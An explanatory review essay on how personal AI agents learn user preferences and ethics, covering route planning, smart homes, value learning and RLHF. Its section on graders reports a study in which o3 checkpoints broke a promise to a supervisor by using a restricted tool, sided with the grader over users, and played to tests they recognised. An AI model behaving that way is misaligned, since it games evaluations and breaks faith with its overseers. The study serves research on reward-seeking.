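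This suits route planning, where the driver has to pick a route anyway. Shafipour and colleagues considered a related method, which chooses the list that minimises the user's largest possible loss. They did not use it because OEPE does not generate questions and already has a few possible stations. But OEPE does choose which three of its ten routes to show, and a computer could quickly score all 120 possible lists against all 100 estimators.

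### Borrowing from other people

Data from other people can also replace questions. Suppose past records show that 90% of drivers are type T. The software should then recommend route A, which has an expected utility of 9.3. Asking about A and B has no value, because a driver who answers B is still more likely to be type T.

This saves most drivers an unnecessary question, but the other 10% get a route worth 3 to them instead of 8. If the software had started from even odds and asked, those drivers would have got 6.5 on average. Transfer between people is therefore least reliable for people with unusual preferences, who have the most to gain from a personal agent. In this example, choosing route B twice would be enough to change the recommendation, so the harm need not last if the software keeps showing both routes.

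Both agents from Filipczuk and colleagues depended on data about other students' choices. Stein and Yazdanpanah propose "preference aggregators" that would supply similar data in anonymous form.

### Comfort, shared rides and smart homes

A building's energy management system has to limit how often it asks occupants for feedback. In *Rethinking Comfort Profiles in Adaptive Building Energy Management Systems*, Williams, Shafipour and colleagues (2023) suggest that regular office workers could fill in a comfort profile once. Schools and hospitals, where the occupants change, would need regular feedback, but not so much that people become annoyed. The researchers planned a survey about what temperatures people would like in an imaginary office and when requests for feedback would start to irritate them. People are not always good at predicting their own annoyance, so the survey could only be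 a first step.

They also propose asking occupants whether they are happy with the temperature. This is quick to answer, but "no" doesn't show whether the room is too hot or too cold, so they would ask for a preferred temperature as well. Silence is also hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues describe an earlier system that treats any feedback as a sign of discomfort, on the grounds that comfortable people rarely comment. A Bayesian system could treat silence as weak evidence of comfort if it had an estimate of how often uncomfortable people say nothing.

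*Fair and Efficient Ride-Scheduling* (Ong, Protopapas and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that let riders help plan the route of a shared journey without having to reveal their preferences to one another. This gives riders some control but also another task, and because the methods were tested in simulation, the results don't show whether real riders would tire of it. CCAIS lists another 2024 mechanism that offers each rider a menu of available cars. Riders have to choose a car anyway, so their choices could provide evidence about their preferences with almost no extra effort.

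Language models let people state preferences in their own words. CCAIS's *Towards Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems Based on Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using them to connect citizens with multiagent systems, and lists modelling individual citizens as one of the unsolved problems. CCAIS's *Citizen-Centric AI for Resilient IoT Systems (CAIR)* (2025) gives a more concrete design for a smart-home assistant. Given a request such as "make the room comfortable", the assistant first checks a store of the user's known settings and routines. If nothing matches, a small language model infers what the user probably wants and produces commands for the devices. Everything runs in the home, so the user's preferences stay there.

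The assistant learns from corrections such as "No, warmer". It adjusts the heating at once, and a second, smaller model extracts a preference from the correction and stores it. Users don't have to answer questions, but the assistant has to get something wrong before it can learn, and a correction can be ambiguous. "Warmer" might mean that the user always likes a warmer room, or just that they have come in from the rain. A system that stores the correction as a fixed preference repeats the error of treating one choice as proof. CCAIS gives no test results in its description of the assistant.

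It does report results for TutorLLM, a 2025 system that recommends learning material. User satisfaction was 10% higher and quiz scores 5% higher than with general language models alone. But TutorLLM personalises its advice by tracking what a student has learned, so these gains are not evidence that a language model can find out what someone prefers.

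## Ethical preferences and value learning in AI alignment

Some of a personal agent's choices involve ethics. For example, people sharing an electric car might disagree about whether to pay extra at a charger that runs on green energy. *Ethical Alignment in Citizen-Centric AI* (2024), by Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, uses this example in a plan for software that follows its users' ethics as well as their preferences on price and speed. CCAIS's *Ethical Alignment of AI Systems* (2025) calls the plan a research roadmap, and the 2024 paper contains no algorithm or experiment.

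In the roadmap, an ethical preference is a person's preference about which ethical theory a system should follow on their behalf. If a user wants their autonomous car to follow utilitarianism, it should do so. Deshmukh and colleagues don't rank the theories, because they aim to let users see their own choice of ethics in the technology they use.

### The four-part roadmap

The roadmap has four components. Representation means expressing ethical theories in a form that software can apply. Elicitation means working out which theory each user prefers. Aggregation combines the preferences of everyone the system represents or affects, and may produce a new set of principles that matches no single user's theory. Alignment means checking that the system's actions fit the combined result. The components would form a layer on top of an existing system, such as a smart energy meter.

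The main example is a system that manages a home's energy under three ethical theories. Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences and counts everyone's utility equally, so a utilitarian agent would optimise energy use for the whole building. Virtue ethics is about the character an agent displays, so an agent with the virtue of eco-friendliness would use renewable energy before any other kind. Deontology requires following rules and duties whatever the consequences, and a deontological agent would apply fixed rules about the weather, the energy available and the user's wishes on comfort and cost.

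To see how these agents could differ, suppose a block of flats has a shared solar battery with enough charge left to heat one flat tonight. Using it would save the agent's owner £2 but would save a neighbour on a worse tariff £4. The utilitarian agent leaves the charge for the neighbour. The eco-friendly agent takes it, although this doesn't help the environment because the neighbour then draws the same amount from the grid. The deontological agent might do either, depending on whether its rules require it to use the cheapest supply or to leave neighbours their share.

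If the neighbour is away, the utilitarian agent also takes the charge. An agent that watched its owner make that choice could not tell which of the two theories the owner prefers. The deontological agent's rules also depend on comfort and cost, so someone still has to find out how much a degree of warmth is worth to the owner. Asking people about their ethical preferences would therefore add to the questions they already have to answer in ordinary elicitation.

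### Whether people prefer ethical theories

Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that ethical preferences are hard to elicit. People often can't put them into words, and may give the answer they think is right instead of their real view. Their preferences also change with experience. For example, a driver who used to care about speed may become cautious after an accident. Preferences vary with context too, so someone's priorities in a disaster may tell an agent little about how that person wants to heat a flat. A single survey can't detect such changes, but researchers studying moral preferences typically survey each participant only once, according to *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues.

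Context is a problem for the definition itself. Utilitarianism applies the same test in every context, so someone who tries to save the most lives in a disaster but follows house rules at home doesn't prefer one theory, and may just have opinions about particular cases. The software could store a different theory for each context, but then the theories would predict little more than a list of the person's opinions would.

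Many of the roadmap's examples don't involve ethical theories. A driver who will pay up to £2 more for green energy has an ordinary preference, and OEPE could learn it as one more weight. A finite weight couldn't represent a driver who refuses non-green energy at any price, because it would imply that a large enough discount would change their mind. The software would have to store that refusal as a rule, but it wouldn't need to know whether the driver is a deontologist.

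In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues in Delft (2024) estimate how important values such as sustainability are to each person. They do not assume that people prefer theories, and they explicitly separate value preferences from theories like utilitarianism, which prescribe how people ought to decide. Their data came from 1,376 people who each divided 100 points among six energy policies for a Dutch municipality. Of these, 876 explained at least one choice in writing.

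People's explanations sometimes conflict with their choices. A person might support a policy associated with sustainability but mention only the money it would save. Liscio and colleagues found that their estimates of people's values improved when they resolved such conflicts in favour of the written reasons. They also tried using the conflicts to decide whom to ask for clarification, but this did not work substantially better than similar existing methods. Giving priority to stated reasons is risky, as Deshmukh and colleagues would recognise, because a person who bought solar panels to save money may prefer to say they did it for the climate.

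There is reasonable evidence that people can have preferences about values. The roadmap also assumes that ordinary people have preferences about ethical theories, but neither project shows that they do.

### The rescue-drone game

The group's first step towards elicitation was a game. In Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Serious Games for Ethical Preference Elicitation*, the player flies a drone over a city and puts out fires. The game has a type of dilemma for each theory:

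| Theory | Dilemma |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Two buildings are on fire at once, one with many people inside and one with few. |
| Virtue ethics | People need rescuing from a place that is dangerous for the drone, such as a fireworks store. |
| Deontology | The fire is in a restricted area, such as an airport. |

At the end, the software estimates how closely the player's choices match each theory and shows the player the result. Deshmukh and colleagues limit their conclusion to ethical preferences in this rescue setting and don't explain how the software calculates the match.

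The dilemmas do little to distinguish between the theories. A player who always tries to save the most lives will choose the fuller building, but so will many people who aren't utilitarians. The same player may enter both the fireworks store and the airport, which could look like courage in the first case and disregard for rules in the second. Even the courage is doubtful, since the player risks only a drone. A better test would use dilemmas in which the theories lead to different choices. It would also select each dilemma based on the player's earlier answers, a method called active learning. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues examine how well this method suits moral preferences in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*.

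The game won the Best Demo Award at AAMAS 2025, a conference on multiagent systems in Detroit. CCAIS's *Best Demo Award at AAMAS 2025* (2025) and AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAMAS2025 best paper, best demo, and distinguished dissertation award* (2025) both report the win. But the award doesn't show that the game measures ethics correctly. Deshmukh and colleagues wrote that they still planned to validate the game with real users and compare it with questionnaires, and CCAIS lists no such study among its 2026 publications.

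Validation would be difficult because nobody has an independent record of a player's true ethical preferences. One option is to test predictions. In *An Anthropologist LLM to Elicit Users’ Moral Preferences Through Role-Play* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT-4o material from a role-play game, used it to build a profile of each user, and assessed how well the model could predict what the user would do. A similar test for the drone game could use dilemmas that the player hasn't seen.

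### Preferences that change

The workshops in which members of the public designed AI agents explored people's values without using dilemmas or theories. Participants, who included priests, journalists and retirees, imagined what the agents might do to their communities. Other people later judged these ideas and placed them on a timeline from 2025 to 2035. Schneiders and colleagues recruited new people for each workshop, which brought in more views but meant they couldn't see anyone's views change.

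Software can itself cause some of the change. CCAIS's *AI for Decision-Making under Behavioural Feedback* (2026) describes a project on charging prices, which influence where people drive. Their journeys create congestion, which affects later prices. A system that learns from this data is partly learning about its own effects. The first phase produced a pricing framework and algorithms that account for this feedback loop.

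That project deals with changes in behaviour, which can happen while preferences stay the same. A driver who avoids an expensive charger today may still like it best. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that preferences can also adapt to what is available. If an agent never suggests stations with restaurants, its owner may stop caring about them. The agent would then satisfy more of its owner's requests, and an evaluation based on that record would reward it for narrowing what its owner wants.

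### How value learning compares

Value learning research aims to have AI systems infer what people want or value instead of working towards a fixed goal. Deshmukh and colleagues make a few links to this field. They cite *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, when they argue that systems should benefit their users. They describe value alignment as an active research area with the same concerns as their fourth component. They also argue that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, may work in closed settings but is not enough in realistic ones.

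The roadmap does not discuss assistance games or training on human feedback, but in both, as in OEPE, a system observes choices and infers hidden preferences that would explain them.

Russell proposes that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are. An assistance game formalises this idea. A person and a machine both receive the person's utility as their payoff, but only the person knows the utility function. The machine therefore benefits from watching the person, asking questions and accepting correction.

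Suppose an agent is considering turning the heating off overnight. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this is worth 5 to its owner and a 40% chance that it costs the owner 5. If the agent simply acts, the expected utility is

0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1

If the agent lets the owner refuse, the expected utility is 0.6 × 5 = 3. The difference of 2 is the value of information. Letting the owner refuse has no value for an agent that is certain the owner would benefit, which is why Russell wants machines to remain uncertain. The argument also depends on the owner's judgment. If the owner gives the wrong answer more than 40% of the time, the agent's expected utility is higher when it acts without asking.

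Reward learning from comparisons is closer to what the programme does. People compare two outputs, and software fits a reward function that explains their answers. The usual assumption, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, is that the probability of choosing an option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

where U is utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β set to 1 and no uncertainty about the outcomes, this is the standard discrete choice formula.

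As with OEPE, researchers can't determine the size of the weights from choices alone, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Reversing the signs of both U and β also leaves them unchanged, so the data can't rule out that a person is trying to get what they least want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations doesn't solve this problem. Researchers have to assume something about how people make mistakes.

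Reinforcement learning from human feedback applies reward learning to language models. People judge a language model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This method differs from a driver's personal agent in two important ways.

Language models usually learn from many people. Suppose 60% of the people comparing two answers prefer A. The formula, with β set to 1, then gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. One undecided person who chose A six times out of ten would produce the same figure. The reward model therefore doesn't distinguish disagreement from indecision, and the 40% who preferred B get a language model trained towards A. A personal agent with one owner has this problem only when it deals with other people.

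A reward model also has to score any text that a language model can produce, whereas OEPE was tested with four features and ranks ten routes. A wider search is more likely to find an option that the reward model overrates. If all the options are equally good and the scoring errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the top scorer out of ten will be overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the top scorer out of 10,000 by about 3.9. A driver can see that a route is bad and refuse it, but someone reading a persuasive answer may not notice the error.

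### When a model follows its grader

A model can also learn to aim for the score itself, which is assigned by an automated process called a grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training. When the grader rewards exactly what users and developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that tries to satisfy those people.

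To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents describing the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that they needed for the task, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

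| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents' description of the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and users over harmless coding style choices. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while its preferences between other authorities changed much less.

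The models' stated reasons did not fully explain their actions. On tests designed to reveal the behaviour, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Some models also recognised that they were being tested and chose the user's preference because they expected that answer to score well. This resembles a concern in the roadmap about people who give the answer they think is right.

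The training run in this study focused on capabilities, with no safety training, and used automated graders instead of human comparisons, so the results don't show that human feedback has the same effect. But a reward model is also a grader, so the same kind of failure is possible, and good scores alone would not rule it out. OEPE carries little of this risk because it only estimates weights and ranks routes, and nobody trains it to get high ratings from drivers.

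### The case against preferences as a target

Even an agent that followed people's preferences might have the wrong goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are not basic. Using a single utility score means assuming that people can trade all their values against one another, but some choices, such as between two careers, may have no common scale. And a theory of how to satisfy preferences doesn't explain which preferences are acceptable.

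The assumption they criticise is widespread. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers and finds that most don't define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a substitute. IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, repeats the criticism that most widely used systems treat alignment with preferences as alignment with values. Stein and Yazdanpanah co-edited the proceedings of a 2026 workshop whose keynote, according to CCAIS, dealt with "trade-offs that cannot be reduced to a single reward signal".

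Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards for its role, which the people affected should agree on. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant by admitting uncertainty about what its user wants, leaving hard choices to the user, and refusing to harm others. They argue that human feedback already works partly this way, because people comparing answers usually judge how helpful or harmless the answers are, not which ones they would personally enjoy.

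One reply from defenders of preference learning is that the objection doesn't apply to narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and give the example of travel planning, where people are usually willing to weigh time against comfort. Learning a driver's weights for charging stops is therefore a reasonable use of preferences. The reply is a weaker defence of the ethical-alignment roadmap, because the exception covers only decisions without sharp moral dilemmas.

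A second reply is that systems could follow informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if they knew more. This works for a driver who doesn't know that a station is always crowded. It helps less with a driver who becomes cautious after an accident. That driver may have learned how dangerous speed is, or may just be frightened, and the agent would need some standard beyond the driver's preferences to decide whether to follow the ones from before or after the accident.

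If software learns agreed standards, such as what "helpful" means, from people's comparisons, it has to allow for mistakes and disagreement, just as it does when it learns preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn what each user prefers, but they think the standards should govern how it uses those preferences, including when it should refuse a request. The roadmap has no comparable limit on which ethical preferences an agent may follow, except that aggregation gives the other people affected some influence.
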